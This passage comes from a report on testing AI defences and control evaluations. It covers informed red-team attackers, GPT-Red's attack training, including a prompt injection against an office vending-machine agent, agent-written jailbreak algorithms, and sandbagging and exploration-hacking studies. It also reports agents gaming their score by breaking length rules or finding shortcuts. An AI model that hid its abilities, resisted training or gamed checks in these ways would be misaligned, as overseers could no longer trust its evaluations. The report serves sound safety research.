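Searching added 53 points, and knowledge of the defence added another 19. But only 24 points were left to gain after the uninformed search, so the 19 points were about four-fifths of the possible gain. Once the attacker had read about MELON, the search quickly found text that had different effects in the two runs MELON compares.

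An attacker also learns about its target during a search, because every response reveals something. *CoER* (2026) measured this effect with a trained attacker that was allowed at most three injections per case. The attacker's success rate fell by 9.18 points when it could no longer see its earlier attempts or their results, even though the injection limit stayed the same.

The effect of attacker effort alone varies widely. *MT-JailBench* (2026) compared jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, first allowing up to 50 interactions and then fewer. Some methods became much less successful under the tighter limit, while others changed little. In the 2025 study, the search attack mostly stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, so more queries would have been a poor substitute for information about the defence. Its designers suspected, however, that running several searches in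 parallel would have worked better.

*Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison because it held effort constant. Its defence estimates how often each possible opening word leads to a harmful answer and steers the model away from the risky ones. Two attackers chose from the same ready-made jailbreak techniques, using the same trial responses. One picked the technique that was most dangerous before the defence reacted, and the other picked the one that would be most dangerous afterwards.

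On a Gemma 3 model, the uninformed choice left a risk of 0.53 to 0.57 when attackers had between 4 and 16 trial responses per opening. The informed choice left a risk of 0.85 to 0.87. Knowing the defence therefore raised the risk by about 0.3, while quadrupling the number of trials changed it by at most 0.04. Zhou and Wang built the defence as a diagnostic tool, not for deployment, so the effect may differ in size for other defences.

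An attacker can also use knowledge of the defence with little extra work. Another of the tokenizer defences that Jain and colleagues tested deletes the pieces most typical of the dataset it protects. This cut the score of an attack that did not account for the deletion to 0.548, barely better than guessing. Readjusting the same attack to the defended tokenizer raised the score to 0.653, and a new measure based on traces of the deletion raised it to 0.694. Nearly all the work in such an attack goes into training other tokenizers for comparison, and the readjustment adds almost nothing to it.

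The most troubling possibility for a reward is that testing with an attacker who doesn't know the defence hides large differences between defences. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI agent that shops from pictures of web pages. An attacker alters one product photo so that the agent will choose the wrong product, and the defence tries to clean the picture before the agent sees it. Three of the defences below are purifiers, which add random noise to the picture and then remove it with an image-generating model.

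| Defence | Correct choices, attacker does not know the defence | Correct choices, attacker knows the defence |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Purifier with one noise level | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer purifier | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, stronger noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |

The three purifiers are within about four points of one another against the uninformed attacker, too close to rank from the 60 pages tested. The gap between the best and the worst is 30 points when the attacker is informed. The noise is random, but the informed attacker knows how the purifier generates it and can average over several draws.

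The informed attacker also spends 60 more rounds adjusting the photo against the defence, so not all of the drop is due to knowledge. In a separate check on 20 pages, continuing to 180 rounds and adding a restart lowered the robustness of the purifier with one noise level by another 15 points, and that of the ordinary Divide-and-Conquer purifier by 2.5. The figures in the last column are therefore upper limits on true robustness.

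### Secrecy as a bonus

Real attackers often know less than these tests assume. Most people who try to trick a commercial chatbot have never seen its design, and a company that keeps the details private does gain some protection. An evaluator can measure that protection by running the test twice:

secrecy bonus = success rate with knowledge − success rate without knowledge

For MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, keeping the defence secret gives a bonus of 19 points (95% − 76%). This is worth reporting to anyone who plans to use MELON secretly. The grade should still be based on the 95%, because the bonus lasts only while the defence stays secret, and the designer can't guarantee how long that will be.

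The case for informing the attacker is stronger when the grade is used as a reward. An AI system rewarded for resisting uninformed attackers can score as well with an unusual defence as with a strong one, but an unusual defence loses its advantage once somebody publishes it. If the defence is meant to constrain AI systems like the one that designed it, those systems may know how it works from the start. Informing the red team also takes little extra work, since the code and the description already exist by the time anyone grades them.

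The red team does not need to know everything. A control evaluation withholds the specific test cases, and the defender may also keep a key or a random draw secret if it can be replaced easily and the red team knows the range of possibilities, as Shannon's enemy does. For example, MELON's second request could be kept secret and drawn at random for each run from a list that the red team has read.

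## Building a strong attacker by training and automated search

An attacker that has read the design of a defence still needs the skill to break it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the source code of 75 defended image classifiers and asked the agents to defeat them. Also providing the paper that described a defence did not help, and sometimes made the results worse, because the agents usually got stuck before the description became useful. Even a published paper explaining how to break the defence made no significant difference.

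The rules of a control evaluation allow for this by giving the red team freedom to prepare. Preparation comes in degrees:

- A prompted attacker is an ordinary model with instructions to attack.
- A querying attacker can also try its attacks on the defence and revise them.
- A trained attacker has practised on many defences and received a reward for each success.
- A search agent writes new attack algorithms, tests them and builds on the best ones.

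### An attacker without practice

The agents in *AutoAdvExBench* had the same job as the researchers who broke the image defences of 2018 and 2020. An attack succeeded if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level. Coding agents designed for other benchmarks broke none of the defences, so Carlini and colleagues built an agent for this job that works through it in four steps. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the underlying model, the agent got this far on 51 defences taken from real research code:

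| Step | Defences on which the agent succeeded |
|---|---|
| Run the defended classifier on an image | 31 |
| Get a gradient from it | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a repeated attack work | 11 |

Of the 51 defences, 40 survived, but for 29 of those the agent had failed to run the code properly or to get a gradient from it. The survival count alone was therefore almost worthless as evidence that the defences could withstand an informed attacker.

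The other 24 defences were simplified versions, used as exercises in a self-study course. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of these but only 13% of the real ones, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% and 21%. An evaluator who chose between them by their results on the exercises would have picked the worse attacker on real code. The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* added newer models, and an ensemble of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. All these models are now well out of date.

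The attacks cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence in model fees. At those prices, attacking all 1,601 methods in the study by Chen and colleagues would cost roughly $800 to $6,000, so model fees were not the main obstacle to testing every submission.

A capable model may also refuse to attack, because commercial models are trained to turn down harmful requests and a request to write an attack can look like one. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) used an internal "helpful-only" OpenAI model, which lacks the usual training to refuse, in some of its experiments. If a tester counts refusals as failed attacks, the defence gets credit for stopping attacks that were never attempted.

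### An attacker that holds back

*Sandbagging* means performing below one's real ability in a test. *Elicitation* is the prompting, tooling or training meant to bring out a model's full ability. An attacker that sandbags would make any defence look better than it is. This is most worrying if the attacker is closely related to the system the defence is meant to constrain.

Sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities, can be very hard to spot. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. One team prepared five language models, and a team of testers had to identify which were sandbagging. Two of the models, named Cedar and Oak, did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password didn't help answer the questions, so any improvement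 it produced came from ability the model had been hiding. The first team also gave some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the testers.

The testers had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified one model correctly. They missed Cedar, which had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, and wrongly flagged all three honest models, one of which was a copy of the weak model they were using for comparison, padded to look bigger. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, which was still worse than chance.

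Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. The testers took one example of a stronger model solving a task and trained each suspect model on it repeatedly. This restored Cedar's full performance on the task. It also worked on Oak, but Taylor and colleagues discovered that only after the game, because Oak was sandbagging on one set of hacking exercises and the testers had run out of time to set up the training for those.

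Training on a different task did not reliably raise a model's score on the hacking exercises. Cedar sandbagged on many tests, and a demonstration from a science test also raised its score on the exercises by 17 points. Demonstrations from other tests hardly changed Oak's score on the exercises. An evaluator who wants a full-strength attacker should therefore train it on attacking rather than on a similar but harmless task.

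Demonstrations also get around a weakness of training by reward. In reinforcement learning a model generates its own training examples, and it learns from the differences between them. One common method has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt with the group. In simplified form:

advantage of an attempt = its reward − average reward of the group

If one of eight attempts earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average reward is 0.125. The successful attempt then has an advantage of 0.875, and training makes it more likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards, so a model could avoid learning a skill by never showing it in any attempt.

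In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to hold back on biosecurity and AI research tasks, then tried to recover the missing ability with reinforcement learning. The models resisted but still performed well on related tasks. Supervised training on ordinary examples quickly restored the ability. Jang and colleagues had to train the models to behave this way. Frontier models could reason explicitly about holding back when they had enough information about their training, but they lacked a strong tendency to act on that reasoning.

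### Recovering ability without training

In August 2026, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, showed that an evaluator can sometimes recover hidden ability without training the model at all. They worked with *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a question. They recorded these while a model was answering honestly and while it was sandbagging, and used the average difference to find a direction *v* (of length one) that separates the two states. During the test they changed only the position of the activations *h* along that direction, setting it to the honest value *t*:

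new *h* = *h* − (*h* · *v*) *v* + *t* *v*

They tried this at a few points inside each of eleven password-locked models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. This method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between sandbagging and honest accuracy on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning did. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the direction.

The change has to be large enough to restore accuracy. In one small model, the sandbagging state was at −28 and the honest state at +68. Accuracy stayed low until the position was about 61% of the way to the honest state, near +31, and then rose steeply. The simpler intervention of setting the position to zero recovered only about a third of the gap on average.

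The evaluator still needs a few examples of honest behaviour, and they have to involve the same kind of sandbagging. A direction found by instructing a model to answer wrongly recovered almost nothing from a model trained to do so. The method also failed on models with an added protection called circuit breaking, which disrupts the relevant activations every time the model runs. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap in those models. Most of the successes were on multiple-choice questions, whereas writing an attack is open-ended.

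### Teaching instead of eliciting

The opposite problem is that training can give a model an ability it did not have. In the sandbagging game, one demonstration raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by 36 points, while the password raised it by only 13. The extra 23 points can't all be ability that Oak was hiding behind the password. The effect was clearer in tic-tac-toe, where most models, including honest ones, went to nearly 100% after one demonstration. The opponent always played the same way, so the model could repeat the winning moves.

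Knowing the type of training is not enough to tell whether it created a new capability or elicited an existing one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced itself, while reinforcement learning may only amplify existing behaviour if it keeps the model close to its starting point. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a formal framework for distinguishing teaching from elicitation.

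Teaching a model new skills before measuring how dangerous it is today exaggerates the result. This matters less when testing a defence, because an attack that gets through reveals a real weakness wherever the attacker's skill came from. In a control evaluation, the attack policy stands in for a particular AI system, so an over-trained attacker leads the tester to overestimate the risk, which is a conservative error. A sandbagging attacker leads to an underestimate, so a tester who has to risk one of these errors should risk teaching the attacker too much.

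### Trying the attack first

The simplest way to strengthen a prompted attacker is to let it try its attacks on the defence. Wallace and colleagues compared a model making separate attempts, without learning from them, with the same model revising its attack after seeing each of the defender's responses. With the same number of queries, revising worked better, especially when the attacker had many queries.

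The attacker in that experiment never got better at attacking in general. It started each new case with the same skills and kept nothing it had learned about the last defender.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red is an OpenAI model that attacks other models, mainly with prompt injections. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, then its best model, and spent about as much computing power on the training as on the reinforcement learning for its recent GPT-5 models. Each round of training goes like this:

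1. The training system picks a task, such as searching a company's files, and a defender model to do it.
2. It chooses a place where untrusted text could enter, such as a search result, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak data. The attacker also sees some context, usually including the user's latest message.
3. The attacker writes an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits a final version, and the system discards the trial runs.
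4. The system checks that the attack is valid and gives an invalid one a reward of zero.
5. It inserts the attack in the chosen place, and the defender carries on with its task.
6. It works out a reward for each side.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The validity check stops the attacker from winning by changing things a real outsider could not change. GPT-Red may alter one tool response or a small set of unprivileged files, but not, for example, the user's standing instructions. Programs and language models enforce these limits. For jailbreaks, the check also rejects requests that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a superficial change such as a translation, because the user would learn nothing new from the answer.

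Some attacks still count as successes without showing a real failure by the defender. In one example from Wallace and colleagues, the defender was told never to use certain symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grading program would have counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attacker models commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this.

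The attacker earns its reward if its attack is valid and achieves the goal. The defender must both resist the attack and finish the user's task, so it can't do well by refusing everything. Both sides can lose, for instance if the defender ignores the planted instruction but gets the task wrong. Jailbreak scenarios use a different score, which measures how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker tries to raise this score and the defender tries to lower it.

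### Why GPT-Red needed many opponents

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of attacks that worked, much like the models that learned to win at tic-tac-toe by repeating one game. OpenAI therefore used many defenders, including some that were very robust against particular kinds of attack. This encouraged the attacker to look for each defender's weaknesses.

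Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. The attacks did not always carry over, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to particular defenders.

The defenders also have to keep learning. When only the attacker learned, it improved mainly against the defender it was facing, did worse against unfamiliar ones and was more likely to repeat itself. When both sides learned, later versions of the attacker were better against almost every version of the defender. The defenders also became robust faster, and ended up more robust, than defenders trained against a prompted attacker, with or without queries.

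### GPT-Red against people

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red* (2026) compares how well the model and people attacked GPT-5.1. The scenarios came from a public prompt-injection contest held in 2025, and none were part of GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for people.

Training accounts for only part of the difference. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it could submit a single attack without testing it first, and much better when it could query the defender. GPT-Red, which could query the defender and was also trained, did better still.

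The 13% figure for humans seems to describe typical individual attacks, not what a whole crowd could manage on each scenario, because Wallace and colleagues took scenarios with attacks that contestants had written, removed those attacks and had the models write new ones. Taken together, the contestants in *The Attacker Moves Second* did better than the automated search. Wallace and colleagues also say that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not generate.

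A smaller test compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 on ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent. Both models could query the agent and apply what they learned on one task to the next. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept making progress. A test with only easy tasks would have shown little difference between them.

GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

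### Training on weak attacks and testing on strong ones

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to make its other models more robust. When training GPT-5.6, OpenAI took a set of GPT-Red's attacks and measured how often each one succeeded against a defender model. It used the weaker half for training and kept the stronger half for the test. This split checks whether the model can handle attacks harder than any in that training set, whereas a random split would have made the test about as hard as the training.

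OpenAI also held out some task collections and all agentic coding tasks, in which a model works on software with files and tools. The main results were as follows.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Strong attacks, task collections and fields kept out of training | Resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the contest scenarios | Under 4% succeeded |
| Direct prompt injections by GPT-Red | 0.05% succeeded |
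| Attacks written by people in the contest | None succeeded |

The direct injections came through the chat. OpenAI reports that figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the human test, one apparent success turned out to be a grading error.

The first two rows don't conflict, because they measure different things. The strong attacks were selected from those that had already worked best, while the figure for new attacks averages over all of GPT-Red's attempts, including the poor ones. A defence can stop 96% of all attempts and still have trouble with the best ones. Some of the test cases are also ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so no model could score 100%.

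GPT-5.6's perfect result against human-written attacks is the weakest evidence in the table, because those attacks were finalized before GPT-5.6 existed. GPT-Red's new attacks are a better test, because GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise them. But GPT-Red had already finished training, against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 had then been trained on GPT-Red's attacks. A stricter test would be to train GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6 and then measure again.

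In other respects the test was harsher than real use, because it left out the protections that surround the model in a product. Real attackers should therefore succeed less often. OpenAI also checked that GPT-5.6 had not become safer by refusing legitimate requests or losing ability. Wallace and colleagues still describe robustness as "far from solved".

### An agent that writes attack algorithms

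OpenAI doesn't share GPT-Red, to prevent misuse, so other evaluators need their own strong attacker. One way to get one is to use a coding agent.

Many attacks on models with public weights add a string of text to a request. An algorithm uses the model's gradients to search for a string that makes the attacker's desired output more likely, and researchers have published dozens of such algorithms. In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues had AI agents write improved versions of these algorithms, rather than the strings themselves.

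The agent starts with 33 published algorithms and their results. In each round, it studies all the results so far, proposes a variant, writes the code, runs it with a fixed amount of computing power and checks the score. The score is a *loss*, which falls as the desired output becomes more likely. Panfilov and colleagues hold back some test cases to check whether improvements generalize.

The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that judges whether messages are safe. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 developed its algorithms on one harmful request, and Panfilov and colleagues tested them on 40 others.

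| Algorithm | Loss on the practice request | Loss on new requests | Attack success rate on new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAO (published) | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| MAC (published) | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| I-GCG (best published) | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| Agent, first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Agent, second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

Of the five algorithms, the agent's two have the worst loss on the practice request but clearly perform best on new requests.

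The 80% is probably a little too high. Each run produced 100 variants, and the table shows the one with the highest success rate on the 40 test requests, which was partly luck. The 48% is also the best of a group, but a smaller one. In an earlier abstract, Panfilov and colleagues reported 40% for the agent and at most 10% for existing algorithms against the same model. The absolute figures changed a good deal between versions, but the agent was well ahead in both.

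In the second setting, the agent developed its algorithms by trying to make three small models, unrelated to the eventual target, produce random sequences of text. Panfilov and colleagues then used the resulting algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist it. The best ones succeeded on all 50 test cases. The best of 25 published algorithms reached 82%, even after a standard tuning program ran 100 trials on each.

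### What the search depends on

The agents relied heavily on earlier human work. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with only one basic algorithm, its best loss on the random-text task was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. GPT-5.5's best loss was 6.03 without the library and 1.06 with it. Both agents had internet access throughout, and Claude found one published method online, but this did not make up for the missing library. The tuning program, which only adjusted the settings of old algorithms, reached 1.41, a better result than Claude's without the library.

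With the library, the agents mostly combined parts of existing algorithms and adjusted their settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to restart a search that had got stuck. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that this was partly due to their set-up, because the agents had to run a complete attack to learn anything and could not investigate half-formed ideas.

The agents also needed monitoring. Late in one run, Claude ran out of real improvements and began using strings longer than the rules allowed and trying many random starting points. This lowered the loss on the practice request but did not help on new ones. GPT-5.5 found a shortcut on the random-text task within eight attempts. The resulting algorithm had the lowest loss of any agent's on the test cases, but it did worse than the tuned older algorithms when Panfilov and colleagues tried it against Meta-SecAlign-70B.

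### Should every defence have to survive such a search?

Panfilov and colleagues argue that this kind of search should be the minimum test for any new defence, and that a defence that fails it can't credibly be called robust. The second claim is easy to accept, because the agents mostly recombined published ideas and a real attacker could do the same.

Requiring at least "an automated search" is too loose. Another agent in the study, running on the model GLM-5.1, had the full library and still did worse than the tuning program. A developer required only to run a search could choose a weak agent, a small library and a small budget, and the defence would pass. Whoever sets the test has to specify the agent, library and budget, withhold some test cases and check for rule-breaking.

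The evidence is also narrower than the claim. The two experiments show that an agent can beat older algorithms of the same family against two models, but not that it finds weaknesses a trained attacker or a crowd of people would miss. *The Attacker Moves Second* had already reported breaking a version of the second target by other means. In the experiment on that target, the agent never studied the defence, so the result is stronger evidence of the strength of its general algorithms than of the value of searching against a particular defence.

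*Claudini*'s algorithms need access to the target's gradients, which rules out attacks on commercial models whose weights are private. Other researchers have since used the same kind of loop without gradient access. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent rewrites a program that generates jailbreaks, and keeps or undoes each change according to a score from three judges. In *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026), a cheap open model proposes attacks on Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, and a fixed program checks whether they worked. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) targets both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Its agent must state a hypothesis about a weakness, and what would refute it, before testing an attack. The agent divides its effort between looking for new weaknesses and following up confirmed ones.

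A minimum of this kind also becomes harder to meet over time. Panfilov and colleagues published the algorithms their agents discovered, so the next search can start from a better library. A defence that passed the test may therefore fail it a year later.

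## Assuming the worst about intent, and what the result then proves

Knowing the defence and having time to prepare both help an attacker succeed. In a control evaluation, the evaluators give the attacker one last advantage by assuming it is certain to try.

### Intent and ability

The chance of harm is a product of two factors:

chance of harm = chance that the AI system tries × chance that it succeeds if it tries

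Suppose an AI system tries to do harm on one occasion in 1,000, and 2% of its attempts succeed. The chance of harm on any one occasion is then 1 in 50,000. Evaluators who don't know how often it tries can assume it always does, which gives 2%. That assumption is conservative, since the true chance can't be higher, and it leaves only the success rate of attempts to estimate, which they can test.

Balesni and colleagues use a finer split, multiplying the probability that an AI system is capable of scheming, the probability that it will scheme if it can, and the probability that its scheming leads to an unacceptable outcome. They think the science of alignment is too young for a developer to rely mainly on the second probability in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a given setting. A control evaluation sets the first two probabilities to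 one and tests the third.

Intent is hard to test directly. Evaluators can present the system with honeypots, staged chances to misbehave. A system that passes them all may be harmless, but it may also have recognised the tests or judged the opportunities too risky. Balesni and colleagues add that a system might act on only one good opportunity in 10,000. In that case, a test with 1,000 convincing honeypots would have less than a 10% chance of catching it, while a million real opportunities would produce about 100 attempts.

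An attacker's intent can also depend on the defence. If burglars avoid a house because it has a good lock, an owner who switches to a cheaper lock because no burglars have come may soon attract some.

In tests of jailbreaks and prompt injection, the attacker assumed to have bad intent is usually a person, and the model's trained reluctance to help is part of the defence. In a control evaluation, the evaluators assume that the AI system itself has bad intent, so they can't count on that reluctance. Training that makes a model less willing to do harm can therefore earn a reward in a jailbreak test but not in a control evaluation.

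### What 300 failed attempts prove

Suppose the red team makes 300 independent attempts and they all fail. The true success rate may still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, and the 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

Medical researchers have a shortcut for this called the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that if none of *n* patients in a trial suffers a side effect, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/*n*.

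A limit of 1% per attempt is less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker may try more than once:

chance of at least one success in *m* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*

At 1%, a hundred attempts succeed at least once 63% of the time.

| Test attempts, all failed | 95% upper limit per attempt | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
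| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 1.0% |

To keep the last figure at 1%, the evaluator needs about 300 failed test attempts for every attempt expected in real use.

The table assumes that nobody notices the failed attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 50% chance of exposure, and that exposure ends the attacks. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.50), or about 2%, however long it keeps trying. If the chance of exposure is only 1% per attempt, the attacker's overall chance of success rises to 50%. Balesni and colleagues point out that, with some safety measures, failed attempts could go unnoticed for a long time.

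Repeating a harmful request can be enough to get a harmful answer from a language model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models without any jailbreak. They first took one answer per request, using the model's most likely word at each step, and then sampled 10,000 answers at random. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful answer for four of the models.

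| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A reward based on one answer would have been nearly the same for Llama and Phi-4. But counts like these are reliable only if the grader is very accurate. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of requests. Olmo's low count suggests that the grader wrongly flagged answers less often than that, at least for Olmo.

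Sampling 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also developed a shortcut. They altered each model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then sampled from the altered model. To correct for the change, they counted a harmful answer that the altered model gives 100 times as often as the original as one hundredth of an answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

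In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used small tests to predict risks in large deployments. They estimated how likely each test request was to produce a harmful answer, fitted a trend to the ten highest estimates, and used it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of requests. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of their misuse predictions were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The method assumes that test requests and real ones come from the same distribution, and the simulated attackers in the misuse experiments did not adapt.

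### The attack that nobody tried

All these calculations account for luck in sampling, but not for the possibility that a better attack exists and the red team never tried it, which is the source of the gap between measured and true robustness. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no intention of attacking the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A limit of 1% for one wording may therefore not hold for another.

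For the same reason, when a study reports that a drug had no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients.

In a control evaluation, the argument from a failed red team to a safe system has two steps:

AI system's success rate ≤ red team's success rate ≤ 1%

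More test attempts strengthen only the second step. The first step holds only if the red team is at least as good at defeating the safeguards as the AI system it stands for. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the red team is worse, and that the AI system would then succeed half the time. Even if the red team's success rate were exactly zero, the AI system's overall chance of success would be 5%. Reducing that figure would take a better red team rather than more tests with the same one.

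Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to show that a red team is good enough, and they rely partly on the team having information and tools that the AI system lacks. But whether the system lacks them depends on its job. A system that works as a company's programmer may also be able to read the security procedures and search the web. Balesni and colleagues consider it unclear whether any red team could be good enough against a sufficiently capable system.

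One way to make the condition more plausible is to build the attack policy from the AI system itself and then give it more training, information and time. This attacker should be at least as capable as the original, provided it isn't sandbagging and the training doesn't make it worse.

The red team also has to want to win. Balesni and colleagues suggest including outsiders, such as staff from government AI safety institutes, and avoiding pay in the developer's stock, since finding a serious flaw could delay a product. They also suggest limiting what the blue team learns about successful attacks, so that it has to find defences that work more widely instead of just fixing those attacks. An AI system rewarded for building defences would have the same incentive to fix only the attacks it knew about.

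### A red team for novices

Finding a good enough attacker is much easier when the threat is a person with little skill. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its AI assistant adds little to the risk of large-scale harm. The developer is worried about novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

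Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to know. The red team then tries to get the assistant to answer them. The team consists of contractors, who are hired for their skill at evading safeguards and paid a bonus for success, and members of the public, who are paid a bounty. The developer replaces contractors who do much worse than the rest.

| What the red team can do | How a novice compares |
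|---|---|
| Attempt the requests in any order and look for the easiest | Needs answers in a particular order and proportion |
| Submit an answer repeatedly, at intervals, and see its score each time | Doesn't know which answers are right and loses time on wrong ones |
| Reword a request, split it up and combine parts of many replies | Can do the same |
| Use the internet, other AI models, black markets and a cash budget | Has similar resources |
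| Learn at least as much about the safeguards as a novice could | Knows the same or less |

The first two freedoms go beyond what a novice has, so they make the safeguards look weaker than they are. The last three mostly keep the test from overstating the protection, as it would if a novice could buy a jailbreak on a black market and the red team could not.

The developer can also make the rules harsher or milder. Under harsh rules, the red team sees the correct answers in advance, so it can tell where the assistant's reply falls short, but it mustn't paste in an answer and have the assistant repeat it. Under mild rules, the red team doesn't see the answers and receives a heavy penalty for each wrong submission, which is closer to a novice's situation. Clymer and colleagues chose a middle course for their main example, with no answers in advance and no penalties.

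Constant account bans would leave the red team with little time to look for jailbreaks. The main test therefore lets its members carry on after an offence that would have got them banned, but adds to their recorded time. A second red team works out how much time to add by trying to get around the bans.

### From effort to risk

The result is a curve for each red team member, showing how many requests that person had fulfilled after a given time. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. The developer combines the curves and extends them to estimate how long a novice would need.

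Clymer and colleagues then convert time into risk. Let *r* be the number of requests, *Q* the number a novice would make per day without safeguards, and *E*(*r*) the time it takes to evade the safeguards for all of them. If *p*(*t*) is the chance of causing the harm after time *t*, then

*p* with safeguards (*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p* without safeguards (*r*/*Q*)

Suppose a novice makes ten requests a day, and the safeguards add 30 days to the time needed to get 100 requests answered. The novice then needs 40 days to get as far as they would have in ten with an unprotected assistant. Many people would have given up by then.

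At this stage the developer puts intent back into the calculation. Experts estimate how many people try each year, how long they are willing to spend and how much damage a success would do:

yearly risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The average accounts for how long different people persist. The developer calculates the risk the assistant adds by subtracting the risk that would exist without it. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and warn that very conservative tests could burden companies with false alarms.

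Setting a reward for better safeguards requires fewer of these estimates. The number of attempts and the damage per success multiply the risk under every defence equally, so they can't change which defence is best. The attackers' patience can change which is best, so whoever sets the reward still has to choose how much effort the attacker should make. For example, one defence might stop every attack for 20 hours and then fail completely, while another lets a few attacks through from the start but never fails completely. The first is better against people who give up after a day, but the second may be better against people who persist for months.

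Clymer and colleagues also plan for an attack the red team missed. They simulate a sudden jailbreak that works on every request and estimate how soon the risk would exceed the developer's limit. In their example, this takes three months because a novice's project is slow, and the developer has promised to respond within one month. The red team keeps looking for attacks after release. A threat that needed only a few days would leave no time to respond.

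### Two years of review and 60 hours

HAWK shows that a capable group of attackers can miss something important. It is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message comes from a particular sender. It was designed to withstand quantum computers, and its designers entered it in NIST's competition for new US standards. NIST advanced HAWK and eight other schemes to the third round after 18 months of evaluation.

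HAWK hides a regular grid of points, called a lattice, in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Its security depends partly on how hard it is to find certain symmetries of that lattice, known as automorphisms. In 2024 researchers found one that broke an assumption behind the scheme, and the designers amended the assumption.

Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, then showed that anyone who knew a symmetry of the right kind could recover the secret key much faster, which would halve the scheme's security in bits. But they thought it plausible that no other simple symmetries would easily defeat the amended assumption, and concluded that their work did not affect HAWK's security.

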